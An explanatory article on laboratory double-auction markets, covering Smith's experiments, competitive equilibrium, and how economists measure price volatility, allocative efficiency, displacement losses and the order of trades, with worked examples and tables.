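# Regularities of human double-auction markets: price volatility, learning across days, efficiency losses and the order of trades

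## The double auction and its equilibrium prediction

A double auction is a market in which buyers may post bids and sellers may post asks at any time, and a trade occurs when one side accepts the other's price. Buyers outbid one another while sellers undercut one another. Most securities, commodity and energy exchanges are based on this mechanism (Pennanen, 2026, *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*). Since the 1950s economists have also run small double auctions in classrooms and laboratories, usually with at most a few dozen people trading a fictitious good. These markets show recurring patterns in how prices move, how much of the possible gain from trade the traders capture, and who trades before whom. Economists measure most of these patterns against the competitive equilibrium, a theoretical prediction that an experimenter can calculate exactly.

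### Values, costs and the trading day

In an ordinary market, nobody can observe the most a buyer would have paid or the least a seller would have accepted. Asikis and Nax (2026) point out in *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* that even an economist with a complete record of bids, asks and prices cannot tell how well the market has performed, because buyers bid below their true limits and sellers ask above theirs. If two people fail to trade, the economist cannot tell from the record whether any price would have benefited both.

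In the laboratory, experimenters remove this difficulty by assigning the limits. They privately give each buyer a value, the most that buyer can pay for a unit without a loss, and each seller a cost, the least that seller can accept without a loss. A buyer's profit is the value minus the price, and a seller's profit is the price minus the cost. Economists call these numbers induced values because paying people their profit in cash gives them a reason to behave as if the good were worth that much to them.

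The basic design goes back to Vernon Smith's *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). Smith randomly divided a group into buyers and sellers and gave each person a card with a number that nobody else could see. Most of these early tests involved no money. Smith asked the subjects to treat the difference between the card's number and the price as pure profit, and told them to trade at exactly the card's number rather than not trade.

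A trading day lasted five to ten minutes. Once the market opened, any buyer could raise a hand and call out a bid to the whole room, and any seller could call out an ask. Opening quotes could be far apart. In Smith's illustration, a buyer with a $2.50 card offers to buy at $1.00, and a seller with a $1.50 card responds by offering to sell at $3.60. Anyone on the other side could accept a standing quote. Acceptance made a binding contract, Smith recorded the price, and the two traders dropped out until the next day. The rest continued until bids and asks no longer led to contracts. After one or two calls for final offers, the market closed and immediately reopened for a second "day". Each buyer again wanted one unit at the same value, and each seller had a new unit at the same cost. Nobody could resell a unit or carry one over.

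Two of these rules departed from an earlier classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. Chamberlin's subjects walked around and haggled in pairs for only one trading period. Smith made every quote public and repeated the trading day, because he thought traders could approach an equilibrium only if they had a chance to learn from experience.

Later experimenters moved the market onto computers. Asikis and Nax describe 104 such markets, modelled on Smith's and typically repeated for ten rounds. Buyers can change their bids and sellers their asks as often as they like, and the computer executes a trade as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an ask. In the most common version, everyone sees all the quotes, and each trade happens at the price of whichever came first, the bid or the ask. Other versions hide some or all of the quotes, so results from one kind of double auction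 may not hold for another.

### A market small enough to work by hand

Smith's first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each able to trade one unit a day. The buyers' values and the sellers' costs both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) uses this market as the human benchmark for markets of language models.

Sorting the buyers' values from highest to lowest gives a demand schedule that descends in steps. At most one buyer will buy at $3.25, at most two at $3.00, and one more with each further drop of $0.25. Sorting the sellers' costs from lowest to highest gives a supply schedule that ascends in steps, from one willing seller at $0.75 to eleven at $3.25. The competitive equilibrium is the price, or range of prices, and the quantity at which the units demanded equal the units supplied. At $1.50 eight buyers but only four sellers are willing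 to trade, and at $2.50 four buyers and eight sellers are. At $2.00 six buyers and six sellers are willing, so theory predicts a price of $2.00 and a quantity of six.

The surplus from a completed trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price determines only how the two traders divide it. If the buyer with the $3.25 card pays $1.70 to the seller with the $0.75 card, the buyer gains $1.55 and the seller gains $0.95, for a total of $2.50. Pairing the highest value with the lowest cost, then the next highest with the next lowest, gives the largest surplus the market can produce.

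| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.50 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $6.00 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 | $7.50 |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $7.50 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $2.25 | −$0.50 | $7.00 |

The maximum is $7.50. The sixth pair adds nothing to it, so a day with five trades can be as efficient as a day with six. But the sixth pair fixes the price. Without those two traders, any price from $1.75 to $2.25 would balance supply and demand at five units, while with them only $2.00 does. They have little motive to trade, since neither earns anything at $2.00. Smith suggested paying subjects about five cents for each contract to stand in for the normal profit of a real business. The seventh pair cannot trade with each other because one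 of them would have to take a loss, which the rules forbid.

The pairing in the table is only one way to reach the total surplus of $7.50. Total surplus equals the values of all the buyers who trade minus the costs of all the sellers who trade, so it depends on who trades but not on how they are paired. Units that trade in competitive equilibrium are called intra-marginal, and in this market they are the units with the six highest values and the six lowest costs. The remaining units, five on each side, are extra-marginal (Smith's word was "submarginal").

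If the $2.25 buyer and the $1.75 seller both hold out for better terms until the market closes, while the other intra-marginal traders all complete their trades, two intra-marginal units go untraded and the day's surplus is $7.00. The surplus is also $7.00 if the buyer with the $1.75 card buys a unit early, for $1.50, and the $2.25 buyer finds no seller left at the end. In that case six trades take place, as theory predicts, but a buyer who values the unit at $1.75 has displaced one who values it at $2.25. The two losses are equal but have different causes, and a count of trades would detect only the first.

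Prices affect total surplus by affecting which units trade. If every trade took place at $2.00, no extra-marginal unit could trade, since a buyer with a $1.75 card cannot pay $2.00 and a seller with a $2.25 card cannot accept it. Displacement therefore requires some trades away from the equilibrium price. But such trades don't always cause displacement, since the six pairs in the table could trade at six different prices and still collect the full $7.50.

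Smith considered an extreme case in which each buyer trades with the seller whose card shows the same number, from $3.25 down to $0.75. All 11 pairs would trade, each at a different price, without breaking any rules. Volume would be almost double the predicted six units, and the surplus would be zero.

### Why convergence needs an explanation

The supply and demand schedules rule out only trades at a loss. They allow anywhere from zero to eleven trades, at prices from $0.75 to $3.25. Yet Smith found that in most of the tests, prices moved close to the predicted equilibrium over a few trading days.

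The traders could not have aimed at that price, because none of them could calculate it. A buyer in Smith's market knew only one of the 22 numbers, plus the bids, asks and acceptances heard so far. In the computerised markets that Asikis and Nax describe, subjects do not know how many others are trading. Smith considered twenty, thirty or forty people a practical market size, rather than the very large number that textbooks usually require for perfect competition.

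Léon Walras's classic nineteenth-century account of how a market finds its equilibrium does not help much either. He imagined someone calling out one price after another until the quantities people would buy and sell were equal. In a double auction nobody does this, and trades made at the wrong price are binding. They also change the market for everyone who remains. If the $3.25 buyer and the $3.25 seller trade first and leave, the remaining schedules cross at five units and at any price from $1.75 to $2.00. If the $3.25 buyer instead trades first with the $0.75 seller, the remaining schedules still cross at $2.00. Early trades at the wrong price can therefore move the equilibrium during the day. Only the opening schedules stay the same, because the experimenter restores them each morning.

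Smith did notice a property of the equilibrium price that hints at a force pulling towards it. Take any single price *p* and add up the profit that every trader would like to make at that price:

*V*(*p*) is the sum of (value − *p*) over buyers with values above *p*, plus the sum of (*p* − cost) over sellers with costs below *p*.

In the first test market, *V* is $8.50 at a price of $1.50. Buyers account for $7.00 of that, but only four sellers are willing to sell at that price, so many buyers will be disappointed and have a reason to bid higher. At $2.50, *V* is again $8.50, but the disappointed traders are sellers. At $2.00, *V* falls to its minimum of $7.50, which is the largest surplus the market can deliver, and every trader can get the profit they hope for. Inoua and Smith (2023), in *Perishable Goods versus Re-tradable Assets*, generalize this into the principle that competition produces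 a sequence of prices along which *V* never rises. This principle gives the direction in which prices move, but it does not specify how a person with one card decides what to bid or when to accept. A theory of convergence has to supply that step or show that it is unnecessary.

Economists disagree about whether to explain convergence by the traders' sophistication or by the market mechanism. Pennanen observes that many models assume sophisticated traders, who follow equilibrium strategies or draw inferences from past prices. He contrasts these models with the simulations of Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, in which programs bidding at random captured most of the available gains. In October 2026, Pennanen published a proof for a market where traders repeatedly submit their true limits, given what they currently hold, and the exchange clears all the orders together at common prices. The limit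 points of the resulting sequence of holdings and prices are competitive equilibria. This result relies on the mechanism rather than on clever bidding, but its conditions differ from those of a classroom experiment in which people shout bids and offers. If Smith's 22 traders all submitted the numbers on their cards and an exchange cleared them together, the first clearing would produce a price of $2.00 and the full $7.50 in gains from trade. It is still a puzzle that laboratory traders end up near the same result when they conceal their limits and trade one pair at a time.

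### The regularities

Convergence is the best known of the patterns in these markets, and the others describe how traders get there and what they lose on the way:

- Prices settle near the competitive equilibrium price.
- Prices vary less on later trading days than on earlier ones.
- Traders also lose less of the available surplus on later days.
- The losses that remain are of both kinds, with some intra-marginal units going untraded while some extra-marginal units trade.
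- The order in which people trade only loosely matches the efficient order, in which the highest-value buyer and the lowest-cost seller trade first, then the next pair, and so on.

These regularities are different from the "stylised facts" of financial returns, such as fat tails (very large price changes occur far more often than a bell curve would imply). Inoua and Smith trace those facts to trend-following speculation in assets that people can resell, and Smith's rules excluded resale.

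In the early 1990s, researchers listed the patterns found in laboratory markets to test whether markets of computer programs behaved like human ones. Convergence alone would have been a weak test, because the programs that competed in the Santa Fe Institute tournaments of Miller, Palmer and Rust also typically reached the equilibrium price, with nearly 100% efficient allocations. A market of programs can match a human market in convergence and efficiency but still differ in how the range of prices narrows from day to day, which units fail to trade, and who trades first.

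## How price volatility, efficiency losses and trading order are measured

Economists compare double auctions using a few statistics calculated from each day's record of who traded, in what order and at what price. *IEL-CDA Model* (Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues, 2023) reports most of the common ones for human and simulated markets. One of its markets is small enough to work through every calculation by hand, with five buyers and five sellers who can each trade one unit. Values and costs are in cents.

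| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 93 | 39 | 54 | 124 |
| 3 | 92 | 39 | 53 | 177 |
| 4 | 81 | 55 | 26 | 203 |
| 5 | 50 | 66 | −16 | 187 |

The equilibrium quantity is four and the maximum surplus is 203. Any price from 55 to 66 is an equilibrium price, whereas Smith's first market had only one. Below 55 the fourth seller would not sell, and above 66 a fifth seller would also want to sell. The buyer with value 50 and the seller with cost 66 hold the extra-marginal units, and the other eight units are intra-marginal. Some of the statistics require a single equilibrium price, written *P*₀ below. Anufriev and colleagues use the midpoint of the range, 60.5.

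### Price volatility

Smith measured how closely prices approached equilibrium with a "coefficient of convergence", which economists now call Smith's alpha. For a day with *n* trades at prices *p*ᵢ, it is

α = 100 × σ₀ / *P*₀, where σ₀² = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *P*₀)²

Smith's alpha resembles an ordinary standard deviation expressed as a percentage, except that Smith measured deviations from the equilibrium price instead of the day's mean price. Some authors leave out the factor of 100 and write an alpha of 23% as 0.23.

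Because of that choice, alpha combines two quantities. Writing *p̄* for the day's mean price,

σ₀² = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² + (*p̄* − *P*₀)²

The first term is the variance of prices around their mean. The second is the squared gap between the mean and the equilibrium price. There is no cross term because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Multiplying both sides by (100/*P*₀)² gives the same split for the square of alpha.

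Suppose the four intra-marginal pairs trade on two successive days at these prices:

| Day | Prices | Mean | Variance around mean | Squared gap | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 71, 72, 73 | 71.5 | 1.25 | 121 | 18.3% |
| 2 | 54, 58, 63, 67 | 60.5 | 24.25 | 0 | 8.1% |

Alpha falls by more than half on the second day, even though the standard deviation of prices around their mean rises from 1.1 to 4.9 cents. Prices are steady but too high on the first day, then scatter around the right level on the second.

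Something similar happened in Smith's first test, where the equilibrium price was $2.00. Between the second and third days, alpha fell from 8.1% to 5.2% while the mean price moved from $1.86 to $2.02. The formula above implies that the spread around the mean rose slightly, from about 8 cents to about 10, so alpha fell only because the mean moved closer to equilibrium. A falling alpha is therefore good evidence of convergence, but showing that prices have become less volatile also requires the standard deviation around the mean.

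Alpha also depends on how the experimenter sets up the market. If all four trades take place at 66, the prices do not vary and all are equilibrium prices. But alpha is 9.1%, higher than on the scattered second day, because 66 is 5.5 cents from the midpoint. In a market with a wide equilibrium range, a moderate alpha may not indicate any departure from equilibrium.

The general level of prices matters too, since alpha is a percentage of *P*₀. Anufriev and colleagues wanted each round to look like a new market, so they added the same random number, between −25 and 25, to every value and cost. This moves the midpoint to somewhere between 35.5 and 85.5 without changing the possible gains from trade. The price deviations of the second day would give an alpha of 13.9% at the lowest midpoint and 5.8% at the highest. The researchers avoided this problem by converting all prices back to the original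 schedule before reporting them.

### Allocative efficiency

Allocative efficiency is the realised surplus as a percentage of the maximum:

*E* = 100 × (sum of the values of buyers who traded − sum of the costs of sellers who traded) / maximum surplus

Both days in the table above have an efficiency of 100%, since their prices affect only how the surplus is divided. Prices were higher on the first day, so sellers earned 44 cents more than on the second day and buyers earned 44 cents less. Economists capture such differences with profit dispersion, which measures how far each trader's profit lies from what that trader would earn in equilibrium. According to *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021), Gode and Sunder's random-bidding programs came very close to human traders on both alpha and efficiency, but their profit dispersion was higher.

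Surplus can also differ from the traders' combined profit. Asikis and Nax include some markets in which the buyer pays the bid, the seller receives only the ask, and the market operator keeps the difference. Their efficiency formula still uses the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, so the operator's share counts as a realised gain.

In a small market, efficiency changes in jumps. The smallest possible loss in the example is 11 cents, so efficiency is either 100% or at most 94.6%. One different trade can change a day's figure by several percentage points, so an economist can learn little from comparing two single days.

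Random allocation is a more natural baseline than zero for judging an efficiency percentage. Anufriev and colleagues simulated taking all five units from the sellers and giving them to five of the ten traders at random, one each. Each trader then has a 50% chance of getting a unit, so the average surplus is half the sum of the values minus half the sum of the costs, or 208 − 114.5 = 93.5 cents. This is an efficiency of 46%.

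The researchers used this exercise to compare the market with a larger one in which each person could trade three units. Random allocation was more efficient in the larger market, but people were less efficient there, so the schedules alone could not explain the drop in human efficiency.

Efficiency also has no clear meaning in some rounds. The trading software in these experiments did not stop participants from buying more units than the instructions allowed, and in 13 of 60 rounds at least one participant did. The researchers dropped those rounds because the experimenter had assigned no value to the extra units.

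### Dividing the loss between its two causes

The efficiency percentage lumps missed trades and displacement together. To separate them, choose any price *P*₀ in the equilibrium range and use it only for bookkeeping. Every trade has one buyer and one seller, so subtracting *P*₀ from the buyer's value and adding it back on the seller's side leaves the surplus unchanged:

realised surplus = Σ (value − *P*₀) over buyers who traded + Σ (*P*₀ − cost) over sellers who traded

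In this sum, an intra-marginal unit never contributes less than zero and an extra-marginal unit never contributes more than zero. The maximum surplus is the sum over all the intra-marginal units and none of the extra-marginal ones. Subtracting the realised surplus from the maximum gives

lost surplus = Σ |value or cost − *P*₀| over untraded intra-marginal units + Σ |value or cost − *P*₀| over traded extra-marginal units

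Transaction prices do not appear in this identity, and it holds even when someone trades at a loss. The software of Anufriev and colleagues also allowed such trades, though participants made loss-making offers less than once per round on average.

In **Case A (displacement)**, the seller with cost 66 finds a buyer and the seller with cost 55 does not. All four intra-marginal buyers trade, as do the three cheapest sellers. The surplus is 366 − 174 = 192, 11 below the maximum, and efficiency is 94.6%.

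**Case B: a missed trade.** The buyer with value 81 and the seller with cost 55 both hold out too long and never trade, while everyone else in the top three pairs trades. The surplus is 177 and the loss is 26, so efficiency is 87.2%.

In case B the identity gives (81 − *P*₀) + (*P*₀ − 55) = 26. The bookkeeping price cancels, and the whole loss comes from untraded intra-marginal units. In case A the total is equally clear but the division is not:

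| *P*₀ | Loss from the untraded unit (cost 55) | Loss from the traded unit (cost 66) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | 11 |
| 60.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 66 | 11 | 0 |

All three prices are equilibrium prices, and nothing in the day's trading favours any one of them, so an economist could attribute all, half or none of the same 11 cents to extra-marginal trading. The division depends on *P*₀ whenever the numbers of intra-marginal buyers and sellers left without a trade differ. In case B one of each misses out, so *P*₀ has no effect on the division. It also has no effect if all ten people trade, which is possible when the buyer with value 50 buys from a low-cost seller and the seller with cost 66 sells to a high-value buyer. The loss is then 16 cents, all from the two extra-marginal units.

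A common convention removes the ambiguity by attributing the whole loss from displacement to the extra-marginal trade. The seller with cost 66 took the place of the seller with cost 55, so the loss is the difference in their costs. Under this convention, the loss in case A is entirely extra-marginal, and the other category contains only pairs who could have gained by trading with each other but did not.

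The convention can still allow more than one way to divide the loss. Suppose only three trades take place, between the buyers with values 100, 93 and 92 and the sellers with costs 30, 39 and 66. The loss is 53 cents. If the seller with cost 66 displaced the seller with cost 55, displacement accounts for 11 cents of the loss, and the missed trade between the buyer with value 81 and the other seller with cost 39 accounts for 42. If the seller with cost 66 instead displaced that second seller with cost 39, displacement accounts for 27 cents, and the missed trade, now with the seller with cost 55, accounts for 26. The extra-marginal share of the loss is 21% in the first case and 51% in the second.

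Anufriev and colleagues summarise the division as an inefficiency ratio, the share of lost surplus that comes from traded extra-marginal units. The average of this ratio across days can differ from the extra-marginal share of the total loss. With the displacement convention, the ratio is 100% for a day like case A and 0% for a day like case B, so the average is 50%, but extra-marginal trading accounts for only 11 of the 37 cents lost over both days, or 30%. On a fully efficient day, no surplus is lost, so the ratio is undefined.

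### The order of trades

Collins, James and colleagues call the efficient order the Marshallian path, after the economist Alfred Marshall. In the example, the buyer with value 100 and the seller with cost 30 would trade first, and the buyer with value 81 and the seller with cost 55 would trade last.

To measure how closely a real day follows this order, economists usually compute Spearman's rank correlation separately for buyers and sellers. They give each person who traded a place in the efficient order and a place in the actual order, and take the difference *d* between the two. For *n* people without ties, the coefficient (in the form that *On the Permutation Distribution of Independence Tests* (2009) gives) is

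ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

It equals 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the four intra-marginal buyers trade in the order 93, 81, 100, 92:

| Buyer's value | Efficient place | Actual place | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| 93 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 92 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 81 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0, which means the order of the buyers has no overall relation to the efficient order. Efficiency is still 100% if these four buyers trade with the four intra-marginal sellers, because the traders then earn all 203 cents of the available surplus.

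Trading order can also be perfect when efficiency is low. Suppose the buyer with value 100 holds out all day for a lower price and never trades, while the buyers with values 93, 92 and 81 trade in that order with the three lowest-cost sellers. The buyers' correlation is 1, but the surplus is only 158, an efficiency of 78%. The coefficient is calculated only from people who traded, so the absence of the highest-value buyer does not lower it.

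The sequence of trades makes no difference to total surplus, so a market can be efficient without following the efficient order. Following that order still helps, because high-value buyers and low-cost sellers cannot be displaced once they have traded, and people who keep to the order for as long as a pair can gain are certain to collect the full surplus. Order may also affect how quickly prices settle. Collins and colleagues studied markets where sellers post prices and buyers queue. They compared queues arranged by value with queues in random order, and concluded that the Marshallian path helps a market reach equilibrium. However, their result comes from a different institution, and efficiency still has to be measured separately from the rank correlation.

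Published correlations often have opposite signs for buyers and sellers. Anufriev and colleagues rank both values and costs from lowest to highest. Under the efficient order, the highest values and lowest costs trade first, so the correlation is negative for buyers and positive for sellers. The correlations they report for their three-unit market, −0.44 for buyers and 0.50 for sellers, therefore both show a tendency towards the efficient order. Reversing the buyers' sign puts the two on the same scale, with 1 as the efficient order.

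Ties cause a smaller complication. Two sellers in the example have a cost of 39, so there is no correct order between them. The usual solution is to give both the average rank, 2.5, and calculate an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Even if the sellers trade in a perfectly efficient order, the correlation is about 0.95, because trades happen one at a time and their ranks never tie.

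Chance is a much bigger problem. If people trade in a random order, the variance of Spearman's coefficient is 1/(*n* − 1), a standard result that *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) also quotes. With four trades, the standard deviation is about 0.58. Four buyers can trade in 24 orders, and four of these have a correlation of 0.8 or higher with the efficient order, so a random order has a one in six chance of looking strongly efficient. With two trades, the coefficient is always 1 or −1.

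Averaging over many days reduces the noise only slowly. Bringing the standard error down to 0.1 would take 33 independent days of four trades each. Anufriev and colleagues had 23 usable rounds of the one-unit market, with an average of 3.4 trades per round, and their two average correlations each had a standard error of 0.15. They also calculated the correlation between people's values or costs and the timing of their *offers*, which provides more observations. That is a slightly different quantity, since someone may be the first to bid and the last to trade.

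Many experiments give each trader several units, which yields more trades per day but introduces a bias. The rules usually require buyers to use their highest-value unit first and sellers to sell their lowest-cost unit first, so part of the efficient order is compulsory. Suppose one person in the example held both the 100 and the 81 and had to buy the 100 first. If the order were otherwise random, the average correlation for the four units would be 0.5 instead of 0.

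The effect can be larger in real designs. In the three-unit market of Anufriev and colleagues, the five buyers' best units have the five highest values in the market, their second units have the next five, and their third units have the lowest five. If all 15 units traded and the buyers took their turns at random, the rule alone would produce an average correlation of 0.71. Far fewer units trade in practice, so the effect is weaker. When the researchers simulated traders who bid at random, the absolute correlations were 0.30 on each side of the three-unit market, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 in the one-unit market.

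A rank correlation from a multi-unit market should therefore be compared with the correlation that random traders produce under the same rule, not with zero. Another option is to relax the rule. In simulations, Sunder and Tan (2023), in *Institution vs. Behavior*, added random noise to the order in which traders use their units and to three other market rules, and found that efficiency, trading volume and prices were relatively robust. These are market-level results, so they do not remove the bias from the rank correlation.

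### Successive price changes

Alpha does not depend on the sequence of prices within a day. The prices 54, 58, 63 and 67 give an alpha of 8.1% whether they rise steadily in that order or jump about as 58, 67, 54, 63. To distinguish a drifting price from a bouncing one, economists use the autocorrelation of price changes. If Δₜ = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ is the change from one trade to the next, the autocorrelation is the correlation between each change and the one before it:

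*r* = corr(Δₜ, Δₜ₋₁)

A positive value means that larger-than-average rises tend to follow each other, as they might if prices were catching up with new information. If price changes are independent, the expected value is zero. A negative value means that falls tend to follow rises. Economists calculate this number mainly because theories of trading within a day predict different signs.

An autocorrelation of −0.5 is a useful reference point because successive price changes have this correlation when each price is an independent random draw from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance *s*², a price change has variance 2*s*², because it is the difference between two draws. Two successive changes share the middle price, which enters the first change with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. Their covariance is therefore −*s*², and their correlation is −*s*²/(2*s*²)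 = −0.5. Intuitively, an unusually high price is likely to come after a rise and before a fall. An autocorrelation near −0.5 can therefore arise even if no one reacts to the previous price.

These reference values apply to long series, but a day in the example market has only four trades. Four prices give three changes and two pairs of successive changes, and an ordinary correlation calculated from two points is either 1 or −1, if it is defined. The autocorrelation is −1 both for the steadily rising series above, with changes of 4, 5 and 4, and for the jumping series, with changes of 9, −13 and 9. The coefficient is −1 whenever the middle change is the largest or the smallest of the three, and 1 when it lies between the other two.

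An autocorrelation calculated from only three price changes in a day is biased as well as noisy. If the price moves in independent steps, each of the three changes is equally likely to be the one of middle size. The coefficient is then 1 on a third of days and −1 on the rest, so it averages −0.33 even though the true autocorrelation is zero. For markets this small, pooling the pairs of changes from many days before calculating a single correlation is safer, as is comparing the daily average with simulated days that have the same number of trades.

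## Experiments that repeat the same market over several days

If traders remembered nothing from one day to the next, restoring their original values and costs each morning would produce the same distribution of prices every day, and volatility would be as likely to rise as to fall. A consistent fall in volatility while values and costs stay fixed is therefore evidence that traders remember something. It is harder to find out what they remember and whether it should be called learning.

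### Ten tests with students

Smith ran ten main tests over about six years, starting in 1955. They took place during classes, so a group had time for only three to six trading days before the class ended or Smith changed the conditions. Most of the subjects were second- and third-year students of engineering, economics or business, but test 5 used a graduate class in economic theory.

In the first test, which had 22 traders and an equilibrium price of $2.00, alpha fell by more than two thirds over five days. The last column below comes from applying the split of alpha to Smith's published figures.

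| Day | Trades | Mean price | Alpha | Standard deviation around the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% | 12.5 cents |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% | 8.2 cents |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% | 10.2 cents |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% | 10.6 cents |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | 6.3 cents |

The spread of prices halved, but it rose and fell along the way. About three quarters of the fall in squared alpha came from the mean price approaching $2.00, and most of that happened by the third day. On its own, this famous example is better evidence of convergence than of falling volatility.

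The other tests give stronger evidence that volatility falls. The next table compares the first and last days of each test, leaving out any days after Smith changed the cards or the rules. A positive gap means the mean price was above equilibrium.

| Test | Days | Alpha, first and last day | Gap between mean and equilibrium (cents) | Standard deviation around the mean (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
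| 1 | 5 | 11.8%, 3.5% | −20, +3 | 12, 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9.9%, 2.2% | +4.5, −0.5 | 34, 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 16.5%, 5.7% | −1, +5 | 58, 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 19.1%, 7.6% | +43, +22 | 41, 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.0%, 0.6% | −0.5, −0.5 | 6, 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 53.8%, 9.4% | −546, +15 | 191, 100 |
| 7 | 6 | 49.1%, 2.7% | −128, −6 | 107, 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 19.0%, 7.0% | +25, −13 | 35, 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 21.8%, 13.2% | −59, −33 | 45, 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 11.0%, 2.2% | −23, −2 | 30, 7 |

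Prices were less spread out on the last day than on the first in all ten tests. If the order of the days made no difference, this would happen about once in a thousand times. In test 2 the mean was close to equilibrium from the start, so almost all of the fall in alpha came from lower volatility. In test 3, however, the spread fell from 58 cents to about 11 on the third day, then rose to 19 on the fourth.

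The speed of convergence varied widely too, even between tests 7, 9 and 10, which used identical cards. In tests 9 and 10, each person could trade two units a day instead of one. Smith expected the extra trades to speed up learning, because traders could correct their bargaining after a first contract without waiting for the next day. Test 10 fitted this idea, converging about as far in three days as test 7 had in six. But on the third day, alpha was still 13.2% in test 9, against 7.1% in test 7. With one group per design, Smith could not separate the effect of volume from differences between groups.

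The graduate students in test 5 were the most extreme group. They accepted no bids or offers until the quotes were very close to equilibrium, and from the second day their alpha was below 1%. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* reports that language models trading in Smith's first market had a higher alpha than the human subjects on each of five days.

### Fewer displaced traders

Smith recorded how many extra-marginal traders made contracts, but did not report allocative efficiency. Across the ten tests, a total of 15 extra-marginal traders made contracts on the first days and four on the last days. Test 4 could not add to either total because its design had no extra-marginal traders.

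Test 6 shows the connection with prices most clearly. Its 12 sellers all had costs of $4.00 or less, far below the equilibrium price of $10.75. Exactly 12 trades took place on each of the four days, as theory predicts, so the inefficiency was not visible in the volume of trade. On the first day the average price was only $5.29, which allowed three extra-marginal buyers, whose values were below $10.75, to take units that higher-value buyers would have bought in equilibrium. Three extra-marginal buyers also traded on the second day, two on the third and none on the fourth, when the average price reached $10.90. The rising price had excluded them, and efficiency reached 100% on the last day.

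In the first test, the fourth day was an exception to the general improvement. One extra-marginal buyer and one extra-marginal seller traded, along with all 12 intra-marginal traders. Prices in this test never went below $1.70 or above $2.25, so these two people must have held the $1.75 and $2.25 cards. The day's surplus was therefore $7.00, an efficiency of 93%. On the fifth day, only the six intra-marginal pairs traded, which gave the full surplus of $7.50.

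The efficiency of the first three days of that test is harder to judge. No extra-marginal trader made a contract, but only five trades took place. These days were fully efficient if only the two people with $2.00 cards missed out on a trade, but not if a $3.25 buyer did.

### Slow and failed convergence

Prices in test 7 started far below the equilibrium price of $3.40. The first trade, at $0.50, was between a seller with a cost of $0.20 and a buyer with a value of $3.50. At equilibrium, the sellers stood to gain much more than the buyers. Smith thought this made sellers bargain weakly at first, since a seller with a cost of $0.20 might be pleased with any price above a dollar. Later that day the same sellers saw others get far more and learned that they could hold out. Average prices rose from $2.12 to $3.34 over the six days and were still rising slowly when the test ended.

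In test 4 the price became less volatile without reaching equilibrium. Every seller had a cost of $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, so sellers could make no profit at equilibrium. The average price fell from $3.53 to $3.32 by the third day and then stopped falling. Meanwhile, the spread around the mean dropped from about 41 cents to 8, as it would in a market converging to equilibrium. Smith then gave buyers new cards that reduced demand, hoping to lower the price, but it stayed 15 to 20 cents above equilibrium for three more days.

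Incentives explain much of this failure. When Smith repeated the design with cash profits and a five-cent commission on each contract, prices were firmly at equilibrium by the second day, and on the third every trade was at $3.10. Later researchers have used such commissions in similar markets, and Kimbrough and Smyth (2018) point out in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* that markets without one do not quite reach the competitive price. Without a commission, some people see no reason to make a trade that earns them zero profit, although theory predicts that they will accept it.

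Test 8 failed for a different reason. For four days, only sellers could quote prices and buyers could only accept or refuse, so the market was not a double auction. On the first day, five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, then saw later prices fall as low as $2.00. They learned from this to refuse high offers, which pushed average prices below the equilibrium of $2.25 and kept them there. Alpha rose from 2.9% on the second day to 7.4% on the third. When Smith let buyers quote prices as well, prices moved back towards equilibrium.

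### A reproduction with 104 markets

Ten student groups are too few to establish how general these patterns are. In the largest modern reproduction, *Competitive Market Behavior* (2023), Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues ran the 104 computerised markets that Asikis and Nax describe. More than 1,700 subjects submitted over 80,000 bids and asks. Across these markets, prices converged to the competitive equilibrium after a few trading days.

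The researchers varied what traders could see, how prices were set and how many people took part. Some markets made all quotes public, two conditions showed only one side's quotes, and the "Black Box" markets showed traders none of the bids, asks or prices of other people. Some markets used the earlier quote as the price, others set each price at random between the bid and the ask, and others let the operator keep the difference. Markets with at least 15 traders counted as large. The most common combination, used in 29 of the 104 markets, was a small market with public quotes in which the earlier quote set the price.

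Asikis and Nax later used the same data to test whether the efficiency of a day's trading could be predicted from quotes and prices alone. Their results also allow an estimate of how efficiency changed over time, because one of their benchmark forecasts assumes that every day is 100% efficient. If the true efficiency is a fraction *E*, this forecast has a proportional error of (1 − *E*)/*E*. The error rises as *E* falls, so a median error of *m* corresponds to a median efficiency of 1/(1 + *m*).

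| Time of the forecast | Median error, first day | Implied efficiency, first day | Median error, later days | Implied efficiency, later days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the day's first trade | 50.0% | 67% | 17.1% | 85% |
| After at least one trade | 39.0% | 72% | 13.4% | 88% |

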